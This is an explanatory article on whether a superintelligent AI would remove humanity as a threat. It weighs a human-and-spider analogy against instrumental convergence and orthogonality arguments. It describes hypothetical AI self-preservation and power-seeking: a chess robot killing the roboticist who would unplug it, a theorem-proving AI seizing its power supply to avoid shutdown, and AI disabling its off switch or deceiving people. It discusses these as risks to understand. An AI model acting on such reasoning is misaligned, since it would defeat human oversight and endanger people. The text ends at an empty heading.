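# Would a superintelligent AI see humanity as a threat to be removed? The comparison with humans and spiders

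## What is the comparison with spiders meant to show?

The comparison with spiders is an informal way of explaining how a very capable artificial intelligence might kill people without hating them. It likens the AI to a parent, and humanity to a spider the parent finds on the wall above a child's bed. The parent has nothing against the spider, but it might bite, or the child might wake and scream. So the parent kills it with a shoe, or in kinder versions removes it with a glass and a piece of card, and soon forgets about it.

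In the AI version, the parent becomes a *superintelligence*, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, including planning and strategy. The spider becomes humanity, and the child, whose role is easy to overlook, becomes whatever the AI values. The parent acts out of love for the child, but the AI could be protecting something no person would care about, such as a half-finished calculation or a warehouse full of machines. The comparison requires only that the AI has something to protect and that humans look like a danger to it. In the comparison, the gap in ability leaves humans as unable to defend themselves as a spider that cannot plead its case or understand what a shoe is.

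The comparison leaves open whether the spider dies, because "getting rid of" a spider can mean killing it with a shoe or putting it out in the garden. The comparison supports an argument for human extinction only if the person kills the spider.

The spider comparison seems to have no particular inventor. People repeat it, but the closest published comparisons make a different point. Cook, in *Super-intelligent AI won’t kill us*, expects a superintelligence to have no more regard for humans than humans have for "ants or spiders". But low regard is weaker than fear, and people mostly leave spiders alone despite having little regard for them. The biophysicist Gregory Stock, in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, comes closer when he asks how much anyone worries about a hornet nest they destroy. People destroy hornet nests because hornets sting, so his example does involve danger.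 But his point is the lack of worry, and he does not believe the doomsday scenarios himself. He thinks an AI would find people too useful to want to get rid of them.

### The terms of the argument

Definitions of superintelligence vary a little. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt its development, defines it in a petition as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, according to CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All* that it means an AI better than the best human at every mental task. Nobody has yet built a system that meets either definition.

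Intelligence can differ in quality as well as speed, as Urban (2015) argues in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, a long essay for general readers. In his example, a chimpanzee whose brain ran thousands of times faster still could not use custom tools to assemble an intricate model, or even grasp that people built the skyscraper in front of it.

The spider comparison depends on the *capability gap*, meaning how far the AI exceeds humans in what it can do in the world. Intelligence alone does not determine that gap. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW in Sydney, complains in CNA's *How would AI kill all humans?* that some stories of doom confuse intelligence with power. He says an AI that set out to cover the planet in paperclip factories would need planning permission and would face lawsuits and activists blocking the bulldozers. This assumes the AI would act openly, which an AI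 good at strategy might not do. Still, he identifies a real weakness in the comparison. The parent already has hands and a shoe, so anyone who argues from the parent to the AI has to explain how the AI would get comparable means to act.

The remaining terms concern goals, and a story by Urban illustrates most of them. A small startup builds Turry, a machine that writes marketing notes by hand, and programs it to write and test as many notes as it can, as quickly as possible, while continuing to improve. Turry becomes superintelligent. Everyone on Earth dies within a day, and over the following months Turry turns much of the planet into solar panels, pens, paper and copies of itself. Writing notes is Turry's *final goal*, which is what an agent wants for its own sake. Making solar panels is an *instrumental goal*, which an agent wants because it helps achieve another goal. ("Want" here means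 what a system's choices steer towards, without assuming it has feelings.) Turry is also *misaligned*, meaning that its goal differs from what its makers intended. They wanted a product that would sell and never meant it to produce notes regardless of the consequences.

Two claims connect stories like this one to real machines. The *orthogonality thesis*, which Urban takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine could go on caring only about notes. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If this is right, many kinds of AI would tend towards *power-seeking*, or acting to gain or keep the ability to bring about many different outcomes.

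### Why the question became prominent in September 2026

The idea of a superintelligent machine dates back at least to the 1960s, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine". On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research at two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic. He wrote on X that those who build AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported the post the next morning, and by 10 September the post had more than 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct. SiliconANGLE quoted his estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within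 the next decade. Fortune also reported that he said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Coxon worries about the systems AI companies are building towards and does not think existing ones pose an immediate threat to civilisation. Others had given this warning before him, so *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) asks why his spread when so many others had not. In a survey by the polling firm Blue Rose Research, with about 2,300 responses, 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) cites that figure but notes that critics have accused the firm of asking leading questions about AI.

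Hubinger's 10% covers every route by which AI might kill everyone. So does the 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, which Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* repeats. The routes differ a great deal. Walsh's list in CNA has five:

- a method that no human could foresee
- an indifferent AI that turns all available matter, people included, into something else
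- an engineered virus
- a nuclear war that an AI sets off
- a society that falls apart under job losses, misinformation and synthetic companionship

He thinks the last of these is the most probable, and it doesn't require an AI that intends to harm anyone. Franzen likewise worries more about people using AI against other people. So "more than 10%" is not an estimate of the chance that an AI will come to see humanity as the parent sees the spider. That chance could be most of the total or a small part of it, and the figure doesn't show which.

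### Three reasons for harm

If a misaligned superintelligence harmed people on purpose or knowingly, it could have three different reasons. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating them as one.

Humans might be a *threat*, meaning that they could damage the AI or defeat its goals, whether or not they intend to. The definition includes unintended harm because a spider intends nothing towards the child. The usual example is that humans could switch the AI off. Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, grants for the sake of argument that an AI realises this and comes to regard humans as a threat, but disputes that extermination follows. The online essay *But why would the AI kill us?* touches on another possibility, that people who have built one superintelligence could build a second. A rival with different goals might endanger the first AI far more than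 any human who could switch it off.

Humans might instead be an *obstacle*, meaning that their presence or choices make the AI's goal harder to reach but don't endanger the AI. A village on the site of a planned power station is an obstacle, and so is an official who delays the station's permit. Whether people are obstacles or threats depends on what they are able to do. The official would be a threat if they could also cut off the AI's electricity.

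Humans might also matter to an AI only as users or holders of resources. *But why would the AI kill us?* gives the example of an AI that encloses the sun to collect its energy, which leaves the Earth to freeze and kills everyone, although the AI never touched anyone. The essay also argues that an indifferent AI could harvest both the sun and the living world, as long as the living world yields more energy than it takes to collect. The sun's far greater energy is therefore no reason, on this argument, to expect the AI to ignore the Earth. A commenter on the essay doubts that killing people would gain an AI much, and guesses at between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. The same commenter still puts the chance that an AI takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%, partly because an AI that developed as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat in the process.

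The three reasons call for different remedies. People who are a threat become safe from the AI once they can no longer hurt it, and people who are an obstacle can move out of the way. Neither remedy helps people whose sunlight the AI is taking. The reasons can easily overlap, as they do in Turry's story. Turry clearly wants the planet for its resources, but everyone is dead before the dismantling starts, which makes more sense if people could have interfered.

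### The frightened child and the clever tarantula

Some people tell the spider story without the parent. The child is alone, sees the spider, panics and hits it with a book. This changes the argument in two ways. First, the parent protects something else, whereas the child protects itself, so the AI in this version acts to preserve its own existence. Second, the child acts out of fright, whereas the parent may have thought about it for a second or two, so the child's spider probably dies because something much stronger than it made a mistake.

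The example of the frightened child is more open to a common objection. Cashmore (2026), in *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, thinks people imagine AI rising against humanity because they credit it with human emotions and drives, which machines do not have. Michael Shermer, a writer known for his scepticism, had similarly argued that most prophecies of AI doom rest on a false analogy with human nature; a reply in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counted this among his serious mistakes. The objection works well against the example of the child, which depends on fear. It is much weaker against the example of the parent, who can remove a spider calmly. The parent only has to judge that the spider might do harm and prefer that it did not, and a machine could have something equivalent to both without any feelings.

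Urban's essay also contains a spider, which readers who half remember the essay may mistake for the source of the bedroom scene, but it has a different purpose. Urban writes that he would be amused if someone handed him a guinea pig that definitely won't bite, but would drop a tarantula that definitely won't bite and run from the room. He attributes the difference to how alien the spider is, and tests the idea by imagining a guinea pig with a tarantula's mind, which he would much rather not hold. He then imagines a spider more intelligent than any human. He thinks it still wouldn't feel empathy or love, because greater intelligence wouldn't change its core workings. He thinks an AI would be even more alien because it isn't biological.

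In this comparison, the AI is the spider, and humans are the ones with reason to be afraid. Urban doesn't explain why the tarantula would attack anyone. He uses the image to argue for the orthogonality thesis, which directly challenges the view of people like Franzen, who believes that any AI powerful enough to threaten the human race would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence. If Urban is right, an AI's power to threaten humanity doesn't imply that it would be intelligent in a way that makes it value humanity's existence.

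Urban's picture is dated in one respect. He wrote that an AI's motivation is whatever its programmers made it, just as a satellite navigator's goal is to give good directions, but modern systems are not made that way. Soares told Mounk that developers tune trillions of numbers against huge amounts of data until the machine can hold a conversation, and that nobody is quite sure why it can. Much of that data is human writing. This makes it less clear than it was in 2015 what the "core workings" of an AI are and whether they resemble a spider's, though it does not show that they resemble ours.

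Urban also uses a spider to represent humanity. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *The AI Revolution Quotes*, he compares people who plan to unplug a superintelligence to a spider that plans to starve a human by withholding a web to catch food in, when the human can pick an apple instead. This comparison illustrates the capability gap, but it fits poorly with the bedroom scene, because a spider with such a hopeless plan is hardly a threat.

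### Ants, gorillas and sparrows

Writers on AI have used other animals more often than spiders, and ants most of all. The physicist Stephen Hawking, in *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* (2018), pictured a person in charge of a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. The person doesn't hate ants, but the water has to go where they live. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All?* describes a construction crew that finds an ant hill where a skyscraper is due to stand, and asks whether they would hesitate to kick it over. In both scenes the animals are an obstacle. The builders want the ground, so the resources reason also applies slightly, but they would be just as happy if the ants moved.

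Writers also use ants to make points that have nothing to do with a motive for harm. Urban says that a machine far enough above us would be to us "as we are to ants", meaning that it could spend years trying to explain what it knows to us without success. Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist, supposes that ants had once been in a position to align humans with their interests, and asks how they would have done it. He is concerned that a superintelligence will have options that people could never have imagined, and that human concepts will fit those options badly.

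Stuart Russell, also a computer scientist, uses gorillas for the comparison instead. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he observes that the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the line that led to humans, and that gorillas now survive only as far as humans allow. His main subject is the loss of control that comes with the capability gap. People harm gorillas mostly by hunting them and clearing their forests, so resources is the closest of the three reasons, and people hardly ever kill gorillas for fear of being overthrown.

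Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) opens with a fable about sparrows who decide that an owl would be a great help with building nests and watching for the cat. They fly off to look for an egg or an owlet, although one sparrow protests that they should first learn how to tame an owl. Bostrom does not say how the story ends. An owl might well eat the sparrows, which would make them a resource, but the fable is about the sparrows looking for an owl before they know how to tame one, and it does not address the owl's motives.

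The people who argue most forcefully that superintelligence would kill everyone mostly expect it to be indifferent to us, which fits the comparison with ants better than the one with spiders. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects both the idea of an AI that hates us and the idea of one that merely misunderstands its instructions. It describes AI as more likely to be indifferent and to kill people "as a side effect or stepping stone" toward its own ends. Soares made much the same point on the podcast Clearer Thinking, saying that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own purposes, people tend to die as a side effect.

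A parent removes a spider from the bedroom wall because it might bite or frighten someone. If the parent knew it could do neither, it could stay. A building crew destroys an ant hill because it wants the land, whether the ants are strong or weak, and it would have no reason to touch the hill if it could build elsewhere at no extra cost. Unlike the ant comparison, the spider comparison therefore depends on the claim that humanity would still be able to hurt something far more capable than itself, or would at least look as if it could.

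## Why do people kill spiders, and does the reason apply to an AI?

Most people who find a spider at home say they do not kill it. In a British YouGov survey, two in five said they would release the spider outside, and 22% would leave it where it was. Younger people were the most likely to kill it, at 23%. iHeart's *What do you do when you find a spider in your home* (2019) gives separate figures for men and women, probably from the same survey, since the gaps between the sexes match. In The Journal's online poll of Irish readers, *How do you react when you find a big spider*, killing and releasing were almost equally common.

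| What people do with the spider | Men, iHeart | Women, iHeart | Readers of The Journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch it and release it outside | 46% | 39% | 38% |
| Leave it alone | 26% | 19% | 12% |
| Kill it | 19% | 18% | 37% |
| Get someone else to deal with it | 4% | 21% | 13% |

The Irish poll drew about 16,000 online votes from people who chose to take part, so it does not represent Ireland, and it asked about a *big* spider. People may also claim to be kinder to spiders than they are. Still, a parent who catches the spider in a glass seems at least as typical as one who kills it with a shoe.

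### How dangerous are spiders, and how much do people fear them?

Very few spiders can seriously hurt anyone. According to *The influence of spider news on online information-seeking*, 248 of the more than 50,000 described species, or less than 0.5%, can cause severe poisoning with a bite. *An expert-curated global database of online newspaper articles on spiders* notes that those species rarely live where people do. *Spider bites of medical significance in the Mediterranean area* gives an estimate for Switzerland of 55 bites a year per million inhabitants, of which 2% come to medical attention, or about one bite per million people. Deaths are so rare that the estimates conflict. *Terrestrial venomous animals, the envenomings they cause, and treatment perspectives* gives about five a year worldwide, while *The Ultimate List of the Most Frightening and Disgusting Animals* gives six a year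 in the United States alone.

Fear of spiders is far more common than injury from them. *Measuring fear evoked by the scariest animal* cites estimates of arachnophobia, a fear strong enough to count as a disorder, ranging from 2.7% of people in the Netherlands to 9.5% in one Hungarian study. In another survey it cites, 34% of 813 American college students reported significant or severe fear of spiders, compared with 22% for snakes. *The “SpiDa” dataset* (Karner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) links disgust to the phobia as strongly as fear. Even outdoors, where spiders are rarely in anyone's way, 57% of the 1,148 American adults surveyed for YouGov's *Insects and Bugs* (2024) said they usually react negatively to one.

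People's fear of spiders doesn't match the danger. Scorpions are much more dangerous, killing about 3,250 people a year, yet respondents in *The Ultimate List of the Most Frightening and Disgusting Animals* found spiders more frightening. This mismatch may not hold everywhere, since the same article mentions a study in which scorpions scored as high as spiders or higher.

Danger does matter to people when they can recognise it. In *Snakebite Envenomation, Attitudes, and Behavior toward Snakes in Banten, Indonesia*, 72% of respondents said they would typically try to kill a venomous snake, while 52% said they would do nothing about a python near the house. Over the previous year, 15% had killed at least one venomous snake and 2% had killed a python. But respondents with stronger negative feelings about snakes were also more likely to try to kill one.

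### Is the fear innate?

Researchers disagree about where fear of spiders comes from. Hoehl, Hellmer and colleagues (2017), in *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, looked for signs of it in infants too young to have learned much about spiders. They showed 16 six-month-olds in Uppsala, Sweden, eight photographs of spiders and eight of flowers, matched for colour, size and brightness. The parents wore opaque glasses so that they could not react to the pictures. An eye tracker measured the infants' pupils, which widen with arousal as well as in dim light. The pupils widened by an average of 0.14 mm for spiders and 0.03 mm for flowers.

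Arousal is not the same as fear, and the infants might have reacted to any animal. The researchers tested that possibility with snakes and fish. In infants who saw both, pupils widened by 0.16 mm for each animal. When one group of 16 saw only snakes and another saw only fish, pupils widened by an average of 0.29 mm for snakes and 0.17 mm for fish, which suggests that snakes have some special effect. The researchers did not compare spiders with a harmless animal in this way.

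Denzer (2018), in a commentary with the same title, *Itsy Bitsy Spider…*, objects that the spider pictures were more complex than the flower pictures, and that complexity can widen pupils too. He also doubts that spiders ever endangered primates enough for a fear of them to evolve. Hoehl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of toddlers fearing or avoiding live spiders, and they propose only that evolution makes the fear easier to learn. The British Arachnological Society's *Spiders in the House* tells parents that children have no fear of spiders until they pick it up from family or friends.

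An AI has no primate ancestors, so it could not inherit a fear that evolution built into infants. It might acquire a fear that people pass on in words, because AI systems learn from human writing. Mason, in Science News, reports that an analysis of a decade of newspaper stories about encounters with spiders found errors in nearly half of them. An AI that learned from such stories could overestimate how dangerous spiders are. For the comparison to hold, it would have to overestimate how dangerous *humans* are, and we can't learn from research on spiders whether it would.

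### What remains without fear or disgust

People often kill spiders because they feel more fear or disgust than the danger warrants, and an AI need not feel either. But a calm parent who knows that spider bites rarely need a doctor might still remove a spider, because doing so takes half a minute and eliminates a small risk. An AI could make the same calculation about people.

This is a weaker reason to kill the spider than fear is, however, because it only requires getting the spider out of the room, and a glass does that as well as a shoe. A parent who isn't frightened would choose between them based on convenience and how much the spider's life matters. Geraldine Wright, professor of entomology at Oxford, says in BBC Future's *Why so many of us are casual spider murderers* (2021) that people assume some forms of life are worth more than others, "but they don't think about it". People who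 think so little about a spider's life have no objection to using the shoe if it is closer.

A calm parent should also make fewer mistakes. More than 99% of spider species can't do serious harm, so someone who judged each spider correctly would let almost all of them stay. But hardly anyone identifies a spider before hitting it, because identifying it takes longer. An AI might similarly find it easier to remove everyone who could conceivably interfere than to work out who would. Its better judgement would protect harmless people only if checking took less effort than removing them. Checking might take a superintelligence very little effort, but we can't tell from the comparison with spiders.

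### How far are humans like spiders?

When people argue from analogy, they infer that because two things share some features, a further feature of one also belongs to the other. This works only if the shared features cause the further one. If a car fails to start on a frosty morning, a neighbour has good reason to worry if both cars have the same make of battery and both batteries are ten years old, but not if the cars are merely the same colour. Even when the similarities are the right ones, a difference can defeat the analogy, as when the neighbour's car starts because it spent the night in a heated garage.

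The parent removes the spider from the bedroom because it might do harm, it is easy to remove, and the parent has little reason to hold back. The spider's size and eight legs matter only as far as they affect these three reasons. Humans differ from spiders in several ways that do affect these reasons.

Humans would have made the AI, whereas spiders did not make us. This should make humans safer, because the makers of a system choose what it learns from and can examine it before they release it. How much safer depends on the makers' skill, and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence suggests that they can't rely on that skill. Being the makers could also put humans at risk, because people who know how to make an AI may know how to change its goals, and a misaligned AI would have reason to stop them.

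Humans can also talk. A spider under a glass can't promise to stay in the garden or explain that it belongs to a harmless species. People could make similar promises and explanations to an AI, and they might have something to offer in trade. A much stronger party may not bother to trade, but being able to ask can only help. Language also lets an AI deceive and persuade people. But an AI that could talk people into giving up control would have less need to kill them, so language probably makes humans more likely to survive than spiders, even if it does little for their freedom.

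Humans could switch off an AI, at least while it runs on machines they control, which gives them a defence that spiders have never had against people. They lose this defence if the AI can prevent them from using it, and the AI may act against them before then because they can switch it off. The danger looks greatest while people might still manage to switch the AI off but it might manage to stop them.

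The ability to build a rival AI makes humans less safe, because it gives an AI a reason to see them as a threat. Spiders can't create a rival to the person trying to kill them, but people might still be able to build a second AI with different goals long after they lost the power to switch off the first. Building one also takes laboratories and computer chips, so the first AI might remove the threat by taking those away instead of killing people.

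Finally, spiders take almost no notice of us. *Spider bites of medical significance in the Mediterranean area* quotes the arachnologist Bill Shear, who thinks spiders regard people "much like they'd regard a big rock". Spiders bite mainly when they can't escape or when something presses them against the skin. People would notice a superintelligence, argue about it and possibly organise against it. They would therefore have a better chance of protecting themselves than spiders do, but the AI would also have more reason to act first.

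A parent can deal with a spider casually because the spider hardly matters to them. Humans would be worth removing as a threat only if they did matter to the AI, and then removing them might not be easy. The comparison therefore probably understates an AI's reason to act against humans and overstates how easily it could do so.

### Why are there still spiders?

The parent kills one spider, but the AI in the comparison gets rid of a whole species. People kill plenty of spiders but have never tried to wipe them out. This might seem reassuring, because if people can live alongside an animal that seriously frightened a third of the American students in one survey, perhaps a superintelligence could live alongside us.

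Whether this is reassuring depends on why people have not exterminated spiders, and they may simply be unable to. *Ecosystem services provided by spiders* (Cardoso, Pekár and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 53,000 described species, with estimates of over 120,000 in total. Spiders live in almost every habitat on land, and some travel long distances through the air on strands of silk. Even clearing them from a single house is hard. According to *Know your foe*, insecticides are largely ineffective against house spiders, which can abandon a sprayed web and build another elsewhere, and no natural repellent that researchers have tested works on every species.

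A worldwide campaign against spiders would also cost a great deal and prevent only a handful of deaths a year. People show much less restraint when an organism does serious damage and they can deal with it. They wiped out smallpox in the 1970s. On a smaller scale, YouGov's *The most common pests in American homes* (2024) found that 66% of American adults had killed pests by hand in the past year and 48% had used chemical pesticides.

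People may also spare spiders because they are useful. Spiders eat crop pests and insects that spread disease, and Cardoso and colleagues describe a substance in the venom of an Australian funnel-web spider that may become a treatment for heart damage. But in *Matt Alexander's Quick takes*, a set of short posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alexander asks whether people who spare predatory bugs for eating other bugs would order a box of centipedes and release them at home. Few would, so he suspects that the real reason is instinctive empathy and that people look for excuses not to kill. After a reader objected, Alexander conceded that he had no evidence for that motive in particular.

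People lack the means to exterminate spiders and would gain little from it, which seems enough to explain why nobody has tried, even without kindness. If so, the survival of spiders gives humans little reassurance. A superintelligence would presumably be much better able to exterminate humans than humans are to exterminate spiders, and humans are a single species that depends on farms, water supplies and electricity. Usefulness might protect people for as long as the AI needed them to run its power stations. Empathy would protect them only if the AI had something like it, and a misaligned AI might not.

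People do endanger whole species of spider, but mostly without meaning to. Cardoso and colleagues attribute the declines to habitat loss, invasive species, pollutants, climate change and overexploitation. Someone who clears a forest for farmland probably never thinks about the spiders in it and isn't trying to protect a child from them. So people's treatment of spiders as a group illustrates the danger of being an obstacle, or of living on resources that someone else wants, more than the danger of being a threat.

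### What the weaker side cannot foresee

Comparisons with animals have another limit, which learning more about spiders would not remove. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* illustrates it with imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. He admits that ants could never bring this about, and that humans and ants both evolved, whereas we make AI. He argues that neither point matters for his purpose, because he is asking what such an arrangement would look like, not how it could arise.

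In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover a large part of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals beside ant colonies and spear them, usually before they have eaten many ants. The ants had wanted protection from anteaters, but the humans breed anteaters in order to kill them. The ants could not have forbidden the farms in advance because they have no concept of a farm, and the humans could not explain the concept to them afterwards.

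In another memoir, a fungus is killing the colonies, and the humans may take only actions that an ant would recognise. This protects the ants from options they can't understand, such as anteater farms, but it also rules out the antifungal treatment that would have saved them. The humans can still lead an infected ant away from its colony, but many colonies collapse.

Conitzer uses ants because any option he could describe directly would be one that a human had thought of. *AGI Analogies* (2018), an online essay, makes a similar point with two cats who agree to sit still whatever happens. A person with a laser pointer can make them break the agreement at once, and the cats won't recognise this as an attack. The essay's other example is the cow, which gets people to feed and house it by being delicious. No human who wanted a rich person's protection would think of that method.

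If a spider could list the ways a person might deal with it, the list would probably include being crushed, since other animals can do that. The spider would not think of being caught with a glass and a piece of card, and once under the glass, it could not know that it was about to be released in the garden. People are in a similar position when they list what an AI might do about a human threat. They list viruses, wars and prisons because people already use or fear them. An AI might have a method that is worse than any of these, or one that harms no one. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that an AI would kill people, and finding a flaw in every method on the list doesn't establish that people are safe.

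This argument is strongest when the gap in intelligence is as wide as the one between humans and ants, and Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest machine in mind. He describes an AI that is far ahead of people in speed, scale or engineering but understands the world less well in other ways. People might be better able to anticipate what such a machine would do, but it could still release an organism that killed everyone. An AI could therefore be as dangerous to us as we are to spiders even if the gap in intelligence were smaller.

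## Why would an AI that bears no malice harm people?

People who think a superintelligence would harm us can make their case without mentioning spiders. Their argument starts from an AI that has a goal and ends with people getting hurt, and it needs neither hatred nor fear along the way. Writers divide it up differently, but most versions include these steps:

1. The AI has a final goal, and it plans and acts in the world to achieve that goal.
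2. The goal does not include people's welfare, or gives it too little weight to protect them.
3. With almost any goal, the AI would be more likely to succeed if it stayed in operation, kept the same goal, became more capable and gained resources and power.
4. The AI would therefore take resources and power from people, or stop people from interfering, wherever that served its goal.
5. The AI would be capable enough to succeed.
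6. People would therefore come to harm, and possibly all die.

Step 2 rests on the orthogonality thesis and the claim that it is hard to give an AI the goals its makers intend. Step 3 is instrumental convergence.

### The chess robot

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early and influential case for step 3 in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argues that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm, because sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defines as tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

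His reasoning begins with consistency. In a talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, imagines someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. This person would drive in circles, using up time and energy without ever being better off by their own standards. An AI that could rewrite itself would have a reason to remove such inconsistencies. Omohundro then relies on a theorem from economics, according to which an agent that nobody can exploit in this way behaves as if it gives every outcome a number, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

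expected utility of an action = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome × its utility)

Suppose a robot's utility depends only on how many games of chess it wins against good players. If a roboticist unplugs it, it wins no more games, so preventing this has higher expected utility. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, argues that if the robot expects the roboticist to keep trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and its utility function gives murder no negative weight. The robot would also resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. It would improve its own search methods, because an improvement helps in every later game. It could also use money for chess books and tutors, which gives it a reason to rob banks.

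On his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro reduces each drive to a single sentence. For example, if your goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, you should try to get more resources. Put this way, a drive is only one reason for doing something. A human chess enthusiast also has a reason to rob a bank, but cares about other things and would rather not go to prison. Omohundro gave his chess robot no such competing concerns. He draws the same conclusion, and recommends building AI systems with cooperative goals and surrounding them with laws and enforcement.

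*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, objects that a chess program's goal means nothing outside the space of moves it searches. More computing power would make the program better at chess, but it would never consider the plug, because no legal move involves one. This is true of ordinary chess programs, but Omohundro's robot has a goal about games in the real world and can make plans about plugs and money. The objection therefore challenges step 1, and its strength depends on whether people build AI systems that plan in the wider world.

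### Bostrom's five goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named instrumental convergence and stated it more carefully. He claims that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to succeed across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. He points out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, but most people do it because the trouble that follows if they don't would interfere with nearly everything else they want.

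Bostrom describes five such goals, and he gives exceptions as well as reasons.

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with most final goals | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can go on working towards its goal | An exact copy could do the work instead |
| Keeping the same final goal | A future self with another goal would work towards something else | A change of goal would make others trust the agent enough to deal with it |
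| Greater intelligence and knowledge | The agent makes better decisions | The agent can get reliable advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same materials | The technology costs more to develop than it returns |
| More resources | The agent can build, compute and defend itself more | Rivals already hold the resources, or collecting them costs too much |

Even an AI with a modest goal might not stop acquiring resources once it had enough to achieve it. Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check would add less than the one before, but if the AI could get resources without effort or risk and had nothing better to do, it would keep checking and keep acquiring more. The example depends on resources being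 that easy to get, though, and people can make them harder to get by fighting back or merely objecting.

Bostrom concludes that an AI with a goal such as calculating the digits of pi would in many situations have a reason to acquire unlimited resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats. He adds in a footnote that humans "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". He is therefore less sure of the motive in the spider comparison, removing a threat, than of the motive of someone who clears a forest, acquiring resources.

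### What does the orthogonality thesis add?

Instrumental convergence would help people if the AI cared about them. A superintelligence that wanted to cure diseases would also have reasons to keep running and to acquire laboratories, and patients would benefit. The argument for harm therefore depends on showing that a machine could be superintelligent without coming to care about us.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence can be applied to any goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve an end. He finds some support in the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. On that view, an AI could learn every fact about human suffering and still have no wish to prevent it.

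Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them feels moved to obey them, an AI could be superb at planning and still lack the ability to understand those facts. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, treats moral realism, the view that such facts exist, as one of four ways to look for weaknesses in the theory. To refute Bostrom, a moral realist would have to show both that these facts exist and that planning brilliantly requires understanding them.

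The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. More importantly, the thesis only covers which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. To show that an AI would be indifferent to people, and not just that it could be, we need evidence about how people build AI systems. Bostrom's reason for thinking it might be was that a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build into a machine than human values. That was a natural view in 2012, but it applies less clearly to systems that learn from human writing.

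### An AI that proves theorems

Invented numbers can make the steps easier to assess. Suppose a university tells an AI to prove as many theorems as it can, for as long as possible, and the AI proves a million a year. Each year there is a 10% chance that the university switches it off for good. On average it will run for ten years and prove ten million theorems.

Now suppose the AI could seize control of its power supply and reduce the yearly risk to 1%. It would then run for a hundred years on average and prove a hundred million theorems. If the attempt failed, the university would switch it off immediately. The attempt would still be worth making if it had more than a 10% chance of success, because 10% of a hundred million is ten million, the number of theorems the AI could expect to prove without the attempt. The AI could reach this conclusion without fearing death. Scientific American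 makes the same point with a robot sent to fetch coffee. The robot has a strong incentive to disable its off switch because it can't fetch coffee if it is "dead".

In the example, people affect the AI's work in three ways. The staff who might switch the AI off, or retrain it to do physics, are a threat. The residents of a street where the AI could build a second computing centre are an obstacle, since they delay the work without endangering it. Everyone who uses electricity is using power that could go towards more proofs, although most of them have never heard of the AI and could do nothing to it.

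But the AI could also cooperate. Suppose it chose theorems that engineers find useful, and the university became so fond of it that the yearly risk fell to 2%. It could then expect fifty million theorems without a fight, and seizing the power supply would make sense only with a better than even chance of success. So whether the AI turns on people depends on what it could get by cooperating, as well as on its goal. But a superintelligence might be 99% sure of winning, and it would then still choose to fight. Bostrom expects the AI that calculates pi to behave in the same way. It would cooperate while that produced more digits, and destroy people whenever it expected more digits from doing so.

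### Soares's answers to the objections

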